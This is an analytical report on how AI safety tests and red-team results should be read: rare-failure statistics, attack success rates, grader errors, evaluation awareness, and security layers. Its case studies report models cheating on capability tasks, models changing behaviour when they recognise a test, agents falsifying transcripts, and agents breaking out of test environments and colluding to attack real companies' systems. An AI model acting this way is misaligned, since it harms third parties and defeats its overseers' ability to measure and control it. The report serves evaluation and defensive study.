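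Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure rare failures with fewer trials. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, collect its replies, and weight each one by how likely the unaltered model is to give it compared with the altered one. A harmful reply that the altered model is a thousand times as likely to give counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 replies without a failure to rule out a rate that high.

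Kaur's limit therefore applies to ordinary benchmarks, not to every possible test. But the method requires access to the weights, which outside testers of closed models rarely get, and estimates risk only for the questions testers think to ask. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extend such estimates to questions nobody has tested. They measure how likely each tested query is to produce the harmful behaviour, study how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries, and project the trend. Their forecasts worked for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

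### When the test does not resemble real use

A clean result on one set of prompts does not establish an upper limit on the failure rate for another. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By her measures, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary conversation, as their designers intended. To find out whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks, researchers would need a large public collection of such attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

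Small changes in wording can make a harmful reply much more likely. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the chance of a harmful reply at about one in eight million. When they asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%. This was the worst result among 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack.

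Attackers also choose their inputs, whereas the 3/*n* rule applies to requests drawn at random from the same source as the test prompts. Someone who wants an undeserved refund will keep trying until a wording works. If they post that wording online, a failure that was very rare in the test may happen hundreds of times a day.

In a longer conversation, a model that refuses a request at first may comply after the user has changed the context several times. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic, in a November 2026 paper, questioned whether a model's refusals of one-off requests are a good guide to how it behaves in actual use.

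### When testers do not try hard enough

Testers may also get a clean result because of poor elicitation, meaning they failed to bring out something the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of programming flaw. Another team then built better software around the same model, which allowed it to exploit 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

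More trials with the original software would have given a more precise estimate of how GPT-4 Turbo performed with poor tools, but they would not have corrected this error.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Even a large trial could miss liver damage if nobody tested the patients' livers.

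Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute conclude that tests can establish a minimum level of capability but never a maximum. They allow a partial exception for deliberate misuse, where testers only need to be better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. Testers who can retrain a closed model have an advantage over a criminal who can only send it messages, but they lose much of it if the weights are public or stolen.

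The exception does not apply to a model that pursues its own goals, because it might use abilities that no human has managed to elicit.

### When the model recognises a test

The last assumption is that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. The main score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than their predecessors.

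Li and colleagues asked each model directly, so their results show how well models can recognise a test when prompted, but not how often they think about being tested unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness the researchers measured. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

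Direct evidence shows that a model's awareness of being tested can change its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that altered a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and decreased when they introduced it. A clean result from a model that recognised the test may therefore be too favourable.

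A test result can also be too unfavourable. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) covers an OpenAI study of whether six models respected warnings. All six did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test than in roughly comparable real programming work. The models often stated in their reasoning that they were being tested, but they often got the purpose wrong. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the test as being about warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it described the test as being about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the warnings as an attack.

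The study covered only six models and matched tests to real work only approximately, so it cannot establish how large the effect usually is. Still, its results mean that a deployer cannot assume a model behaves worse in use than in tests.

Developers have started to measure how common test awareness is, but know less about its effects. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's automated reviewers judged test awareness to have shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

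If a model recognises the test and follows the same strategy throughout, ten thousand clean replies may be little better evidence of how it behaves in use than a few would be.

### Why one failure can be enough

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how bad a failure is. When the acceptable rate is half the risky rate, a single failure in Kaur's calculation can at most double the odds that the model is risky, whether the model insulted a customer or gave working instructions for a nerve agent.

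Kaur considers costs when she decides how strong a clean result needs to be. She also separates whether a model can produce a harmful output from how often it does so. Suppose a testing procedure wrongly reports dangerous instructions from 5% of the models that cannot produce them. One such report would multiply the odds that the model can produce them by up to 20, and independent experts could strengthen the finding by repeating the test. No number of refusals would provide similarly strong evidence that the model cannot produce them.

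For catastrophic harms, whether a failure can happen at all often matters more than its frequency. A retailer can reasonably wait to see how often its chatbot is rude before paying for a repair. But if the chatbot gives a stranger the whole customer database even once, the retailer should disconnect it that day, without first measuring the failure rate.

### What a found failure leaves unknown

A single failure does not show how common the failure is. Testers may have found it on the first attempt or after a month of work, and readers need the number of attempts to know which. Even then, the failure rate applies only to the method the testers used. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI now uses AI agents to search for misbehaviour in its models. The results depend on the agents' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur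 in real use.

Even a few attempts can be informative when testers do report all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of UK AISI's simulated company network in all 12 attempts. By the same reasoning as for a clean result, its true success rate under those conditions is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The calculation does not show how often it would succeed against a company with human defenders.

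A failure by the model does not establish how much harm would follow. CSET notes that the help a cyberattacker gets from a language model depends on the attacker's existing skill, how they use the model and the network they are attacking. A test of the model alone cannot account for the network. A model may give a criminal instructions that do not work, or that the criminal could easily have found elsewhere. But an error that looks harmless can be serious in some products, as when a chatbot invents a refund policy that the retailer then has to honour.

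Finally, finding a failure does not show whether a repair will work more generally. If the developer trains the model to refuse the reported prompt and then tests it on that prompt, a refusal may show only that the model has learned to recognise those words. Kaur distinguishes such refusals from a reliable tendency to avoid the harm itself. Attackers have got round models' refusals by putting a request in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role-play.

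A better retest would use wordings that the developer did not use in the repair. If the model refused all 100 wordings in such a test, its failure rate for wordings of that kind could still be as high as about 3% under the 3/*n* rule. The test would set no limit on the failure rate for other types of attack, so Kaur wants developers to report success rates for attack families they held back from training as well as for familiar ones.

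## When results from different programmes can be compared

A deployer choosing between two models may find an attack success rate for each, perhaps one in a system card and the other in a security firm's report. The model with the lower rate may not be the safer one, because the two groups of testers may have attacked different kinds of model version, allowed themselves different numbers of attempts or used different definitions of success. Any of these can change a rate by more than the real difference between the models.

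### What an attack success rate counts

Testers usually calculate an attack success rate as the share of goals an attacker achieves, although the term suggests the share of attacks that succeed (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). A goal is one harmful request, such as asking for help with a phishing website, and a tester may try many versions of it. If one success in fifty tries counts as achieving the goal, the rate can be much higher than the share of tries that worked.

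Chouldechova and colleagues regard a published attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. Comparing two rates is meaningful if two conditions are met. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are of the same kind, so that a difference between them would reveal something about safety. The second, measurement validity, is that each published rate accurately measures its own probability. A medical trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another would lack conceptual coherence, and recruiting more patients would not fix this.

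One of their examples is a paper in which Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their new attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an established one. They collected one reply to each harmful request for the established attack and 392 for their own. From the 392, they picked the reply that looked most harmful and counted a success if it was harmful. Even if each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but the difference between these two figures is not evidence that it is.

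Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repetition alone would produce a harmful reply. They sent 160 requests from another study to a smaller Llama 2 model, without disguising them, and collected 50 replies to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was harmful. In the original study, the best of 17 specialised attacks had reached 88% with about as many tries, while a single try with the plain request had reached 31%. The two teams used different graders, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable either. But the result suggests that much of the attacks' apparent success came from repeated tries.

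### How repeated attempts raise the rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after a hundred. Three teams could therefore test the same model equally carefully and publish success rates of 5%, 40% and 99% because they allowed one, ten and a hundred attempts.

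Gray Swan estimated an 8.5% chance that a prompt injection would succeed against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts at each scenario. If the attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the chance per attempt would be about 0.6%. If another developer reported 2% for single attempts at the same scenarios, its model would look about four times as safe as Astra, but under the same assumptions at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against it about 26% of the time.

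*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) proposes five fairness rules for jailbreak research because studies differ in their query budgets, their assumptions about the attacker and how they select results. Its own list of attacks includes families with budgets of 5 and 36 queries per run. If each query had an independent 5% chance of success, 23% of runs would succeed with 5 queries and 84% with 36.

Real attempts are not independent, so nobody can use the formula to convert one published rate into another. One reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always complies with five requests out of a hundred and never with the other 95. The attack success rate is 5% after one attempt per request and still 5% after a thousand. Another model might have a 5% chance of complying with each request on each attempt, and would comply with nearly all of them if someone kept trying. A test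 with one attempt per request could not distinguish these models.

Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this. When they varied how randomly a model chose its words, the success rate for single attempts stayed at about 20% in most settings. But the rate for 49 attempts rose as the replies became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

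Attackers also learn from refusals, which can make a later attempt more likely to succeed than the first. In a finished product, later attempts may instead be less likely to succeed, because the developer can ban an account after a few suspicious messages. Testers could deal with much of this by reporting the success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, instead of leaving readers to calculate them.

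### How graders distort a comparison

Someone, or more often another model, has to decide whether each reply was harmful. If the grader makes mistakes, the expected success rate is

(share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Using the same grader for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which both models produce harmful replies half the time and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each, but it labels 60% of the first model's replies harmful and 46% of the second's. This would happen if the grader caught 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flagged 30% of its harmless ones, but caught only 76% of the second model's harmful replies and wrongly flagged 16% of its harmless ones.

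Two graders often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, an error they rarely made with other models.

The choice of test requests can also make results misleading. One study reported that attacks seeking forbidden political help succeeded more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the study's ten political requests and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A model that answered all ten would have looked very unsafe while doing little that its developer prohibited.

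Testers deal with grading errors in different ways. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), a Cisco study of open-weight models, warns that its AI grader may have produced false positives and false negatives. Franco (2026), who attacked Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, had a panel of judge models re-examine every apparent success and counted only those the panel confirmed. This removes many false alarms but may discard real successes that some judges miss. A low success rate under Franco's rule is therefore not evidence that a model is safer than one with a higher rate from a single grader.

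### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Scoring rules also affect measurements of capability. METR's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's results.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

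| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

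According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the standard scoring rule puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success multiplies Sol's figure by more than 20. METR would have to rescore the Claude models in the same way to compare them with that higher figure.

Even applying the standard rule to every model may not make the comparison fair. METR records a failure when a model cheats, even on a task it could have solved honestly, so the rule may understate the ability of models that cheat often. METR adds that the prompts and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. It does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its judgement that Sol was not far beyond other leading models rested instead on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

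### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on the same day. They tested the models through the API rather than the consumer products, and each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the tests could run.

OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed higher-priority instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for excessive agreement with users, whistleblowing, attempts at self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to evade oversight. Both companies also ran their tests on their own models.

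The Claude models followed their instructions about as well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On the tests for invented facts, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few errors but also gave few correct answers. Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 was sometimes too agreeable.

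In one jailbreak test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions, in about 20 variations, to Opus 4, Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini. An automatic grader scored the two Claude models slightly below the two OpenAI models. OpenAI's staff then read a large selection of the supposed failures and concluded that grader errors explained most of the gap. The errors affected every model but were more common for Claude, because the grader tended to recognise blunt refusals and miss subtler ones. For example, when asked to help a landlord disguise discrimination, Sonnet 4 refused outright and passed. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure.

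Each company's tests also suited some models better than others. OpenAI replayed conversations that its red teamers had developed against particular OpenAI models, so they targeted those models' weaknesses and might have missed Claude's. It had also developed almost all its scheming scenarios against its own smaller models. Anthropic used software it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of transcripts. For a test of hidden sabotage, Anthropic instead used each company's built-in support for tools. However, its software did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have held back o3 and o4-mini in particular. Claude succeeded at sabotage much more often than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how capable each model was in this set-up.

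The two sets of results come from different configurations of Claude. OpenAI usually turned on Claude's reasoning mode, while Anthropic left it off in its largest set of tests. This can greatly affect the results. When OpenAI tested whether it could make a maths tutor reveal answers, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did far better than Opus 4 with it.

Both companies warned against turning the results into a ranking. OpenAI wrote that it was "not aiming for exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", since it had different access to the other company's models and knew its own much better. Bowman and colleagues also preferred broad impressions to precise comparisons. They considered the absolute scores from their main automated test meaningless because the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting instructions. However, they thought that clear differences between models' scores generally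 reflected real differences between the models.

Some findings hold despite these problems. Both companies, using different tests and graders, found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. OpenAI had found grader errors for those two models as well, but far too few to explain the gap. The evidence for ranking o3 above the Claude models is weaker. o3 looked better in Anthropic's main test of misuse, but not in a second test that used a different automated tester.

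### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, report Cisco's tests of 15 closed models. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. Cisco also carried out 6,986 multi-turn attacks across the 15 models, in which the attacker could respond to what the model had said. The results for six configurations show how much the order changes:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
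|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

Someone who saw only the single-turn results would choose Gemini 3 Pro over Nova 2 Lite, but the multi-turn results strongly favour Nova. Conley and Chang conclude that a low single-turn rate is not a reliable sign that a model will resist a persistent attacker, and the table supports this conclusion.

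Conley and Chang go too far when they describe the rise in GPT-5.4's attack success rate, from 2.74% in the single-turn test to 24.68% in the multi-turn test, as a ninefold increase under pressure. If the extra turns were the only difference, no model should resist attacks better in the multi-turn test, because an attacker who succeeds with the first message can stop there. Yet all three Nova models did much better in that test. The two tests must therefore differ in other ways, such as the requests, the types of attack or what counts as one attempt. Conley and Chang's data contain nearly five multi-turn "attacks" per conversation, so the multi-turn rate is not the share of conversations in which the attacker succeeded.

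Small differences within the multi-turn column mean little. Six models scored between 11.16% and 13.53%, but with an average of about 466 attacks per model, rates in that range have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points, even if every attack is independent. Attacks within the same conversation probably are not, so the real margin is likely larger.

Cisco deliberately included prompts with high success rates, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the original graders' outcome labels. They tested models without a deployer's instructions or filters. Their rates therefore describe performance on this collection of attacks and do not predict how often a customer-service chatbot will fail.

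The two Grok configurations can be compared much more directly, because Cisco ran the same tests on the same model and changed only whether reasoning was on. The multi-turn rate differed by 44.83 points. A deployer that switches reasoning off to get faster or cheaper replies could lose much of the protection it expected from a published result.

### Scale's cyber-misuse tests

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, ran a narrower test in September 2026. It sent six models 1,849 single-turn prompts, all written by people, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for winning the model's cooperation (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*). An AI judge recorded a violation when a reply served an offensive cyber purpose and was specific enough to act on.

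An open-weight model had the highest rate, at 44%. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%. The sampling error for the highest rate is about two percentage points, so chance does not explain the gap. The models might rank differently in longer conversations, where Cisco's ranking changed so much.

Scale's full scoring method measures more than a violation rate. Graders first rate how harmful the request is without seeing the reply, then rate how much the reply would help the user cause harm. A working vulnerability scanner counts as a medium problem if the user wanted to check their own code, and a critical one if the user had named a target. Two models with the same violation rate could therefore differ greatly in how serious their violations were. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure, so a model cannot do well under the full method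 by refusing everything.

The difference between Scale's "under 1%" and Cisco's 2.19% is not evidence that models improved between May and November. Cisco's prompts cover subjects such as hate speech and profanity, while Scale's are all about cyberattacks, and the two companies define success differently.

Both firms sell services in this area. Oathout and colleagues write that Scale does this work for frontier laboratories, businesses and public bodies, and Cisco uses its open-weight results to urge organisations to adopt AI security products and regular red teaming. Worrying results help sell these services, which is a reason to prefer findings reproduced by someone with no product to sell, though it does not make the firms' results wrong.

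### Comparisons that hold

Comparisons between models are most reliable when testers use the same attacks, budget, grader and configuration for each model and state the uncertainty. Some outside groups now do roughly this. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) applies a single protocol to seven models, with tests in 18 languages. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

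*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that these costs differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), defines a reliable jailbreak as one that succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the three fields. The ranking is more credible because it stayed the same under other ways of estimating the cost, although the figures changed. The ranking does not show whether Fable 5 or Sol is safer, because FAR.AI has only a lower limit on the cost of jailbreaking each.

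Testing models with "the same attacks" can mean sending each one an identical list or spending the same time and money attacking each. An identical list is a good test of how the models handle attacks already in circulation, but a list developed against one of the models, like OpenAI's replayed conversations, may be unfair to that model. To compare how models would withstand a determined attacker, it is fairer to spend the same time and money on each and let the attackers adapt.

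The retailer from the earlier examples could compare two models itself. It would give both the same instructions, refund tool and safeguards, try each of 1,000 prepared attacks once on each model, and have graders judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If one model failed 3% of the time and the other 5%, the two-percentage-point difference would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. This would be reasonable evidence that the first model resists such attacks better in the retailer's product. With only 200 attacks, the margin would be about 3.8 points, and the retailer could not tell which model was better.

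## What separates a partial test from a full security assessment

The retailer could run this comparison perfectly, choose the more resistant model, and still leak its customers' addresses because someone left the order database open to the internet. Testing the model is a partial test of the product. A full assessment also examines the other layers inside its declared boundary, most of which have little to do with how the model answers messages.

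### Ten layers and the evidence each one needs

The table gives a typical failure for each layer of a product like the retailer's chatbot.

| Layer | Typical failure | Evidence needed | Can prompting the model reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | The model agrees to an undeserved refund | Repeated attacks, with the number of attempts | Yes |
| Safeguards | A classifier misses a harmful request in Welsh | Attacks with the classifier on and off, and its logs | Partly. A refusal may come from the model or the classifier |
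| Application and retrieved documents | The chatbot obeys instructions hidden in a customer's uploaded receipt | Planted documents, and a review of what the application passes to the model | Partly. Testers must control the documents as well as the messages |
| Tools and permissions | The refund tool accepts £1,000 despite the £100 limit | The tool's settings, and direct tests of the tool | Partly. The model has to attempt the forbidden action |
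| Hosting and tenant separation (keeping apart customers who share servers) | One retailer's chat logs appear in another's account | Server settings, and tests from two accounts | Rarely |
| Weights and training pipeline | A thief copies the weights, or someone plants a backdoor in the training data | Access records, and the origin of the data | Theft, no. A backdoor, only if a tester hits on the trigger |
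| Suppliers | A faulty update to someone else's software exposes the order database | A list of components, and the suppliers' own test results | Rarely |
| Staff and insider risk | A support employee sells customers' addresses | Interviews, access rights and records of who looked at what | No |
| Monitoring and incident response | An alert arrives on Saturday and nobody reads it until Monday | Unannounced drills, and response times | Partly. A prompt can set off an alert but does not show who responds |
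| Test environment | A simulated network has a live internet connection | Network checks before the test, and logs during it | Only by accident |

Where prompting can only partly test a system, it often shows an outcome without its cause. If a retailer's chatbot declines to refund £1,000, the tester knows only that the model declined this time. The refund tool might still have accepted the amount, in which case the retailer would find out when a customer's wording got past the model.

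AI red teams often neglect the layers furthest from the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. For example, a dishonest support employee who already has access to order records can misuse them without a jailbreak. The paper also reports that datasets and data pipelines often get too little scrutiny until something goes wrong in a finished product.

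Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw a conclusion about the whole system or company. They say risk comes from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it.

The retailer can't examine every layer itself, because the developer holds the weights and training records and a cloud provider may run the servers. The retailer's assessors can leave these layers out of scope as long as they say so, and they can ask the developer and the provider for evidence about them.

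### Irregular's misconfigured test network

Irregular, the security firm that tested GPT-6.2 Astra, runs simulated cyberattacks for several developers. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional network and retrieve hidden information. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real systems during such exercises because the simulated network had an internet connection that the developers did not know about.

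Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the more detailed account. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data.

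The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, after the Hugging Face attack prompted it to look. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

The main failure was in the test environment. Irregular had also given one fictional target a name that matched a real website's. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers normally check for such matches but missed this little-known site. The supplier layer failed too, because Anthropic and Irregular had different ideas of what the network allowed. Monitoring failed as well, because neither company examined the logs closely enough to notice the problem for about three months.

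Someone could have reviewed each part separately and found nothing wrong. The prompt was clear, and Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests, so a connection on one of its networks would not necessarily look like a fault. The danger came from combining the prompt with the connection, because a model that has been told it is offline has reason to treat every system it finds as fictional.

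A model-level test would have shown whether Claude found the hidden information. It might also have shown how Claude responds to signs that a target is real, which varied among the three models. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

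Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents. It considers them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the prompt had misled the models. This is fair for most of what happened, but it doesn't excuse Opus 4.7, which continued after working out the truth. Anthropic also says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions, but the incidents can't confirm this because the safeguards were off.

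An engineer could have checked for the internet connection before the first run. A model's score would not have revealed it, and more runs would have been an inefficient way to find it. The incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If such cases were spread evenly, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of producing one, and someone would then have to spot it in the transcripts. Irregular says the incidents usually came hundreds of turns into a simulation. Its logs were also full of simulated attacks, which ordinary monitoring software flags as suspicious.

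Irregular traces the issue to one test scenario, while Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. The accounts may differ because Irregular's post deals mainly with the first incident, but readers cannot check. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details of its repairs. The Record quotes a critic as saying "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader" and complaining that it lacked dates and named nobody responsible for the corrections.

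### The break-in at Hugging Face

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and some discovered they could use it to leave messages for other agents. OpenAI says the agents, which were running with reduced safeguards, then exploited flaws in this shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other companies' systems. Most of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

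Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs. The agents looked for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

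At least three layers failed:

- **Test environment.** The shared package store gave supposedly isolated agents a way to communicate, and eventually a way out.
- **Monitoring and incident response.** Agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. In early July, their heavy use of the package store caused an outage. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given agents administrator access and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating through the new copy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on others.
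- **Model behaviour.** The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Even so, more than 90% of those active on the message board during the attack joined in.

A test of one agent could have provided a useful warning. Given an impossible task, the agent would probably have looked for ways to cheat, and its reasoning would have shown this. But the test could not have shown what hundreds of agents would do together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which a lone agent has no opportunity to do.

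The test score could have been misleading because OpenAI's scoring program did not read transcripts. An agent could have submitted one of the answers it had worked out by cheating and received full marks. Someone who saw only the scores might then have concluded that the model was an excellent hacker that stayed within its instructions.

### What METR's investigation left out

The investigation is also an example of a partial outside assessment, and Wijk and colleagues describe its limits in detail. OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed to seven questions, on matters such as which models took part, how those models reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The assessment did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It therefore provides little evidence about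 whether a similar breach could happen again.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They say each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, so a report written after the planned two days would have been considerably weaker.

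The investigators also could not run the main model involved. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems. Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts as experiments, and the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, and it removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

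The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They caught some of these AI analysts' errors and expected that they had missed others. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them about what the other agents had done.

These limits weaken some findings more than others. The counts of messages and agents are fairly reliable, because the investigators could check them against two sets of records. Their descriptions of why the agents acted as they did depend more on excerpts that Sol selected. They did not try to explain how training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation of causes would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching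 the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators had interviews and most of the relevant transcripts, but they did not run every model or search the training data.

### Assurance levels and embedded assessments

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. These differ from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what a tester can reach. At the lower assurance levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system's properties. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's claims and examine more of its systems, procedures and risks.

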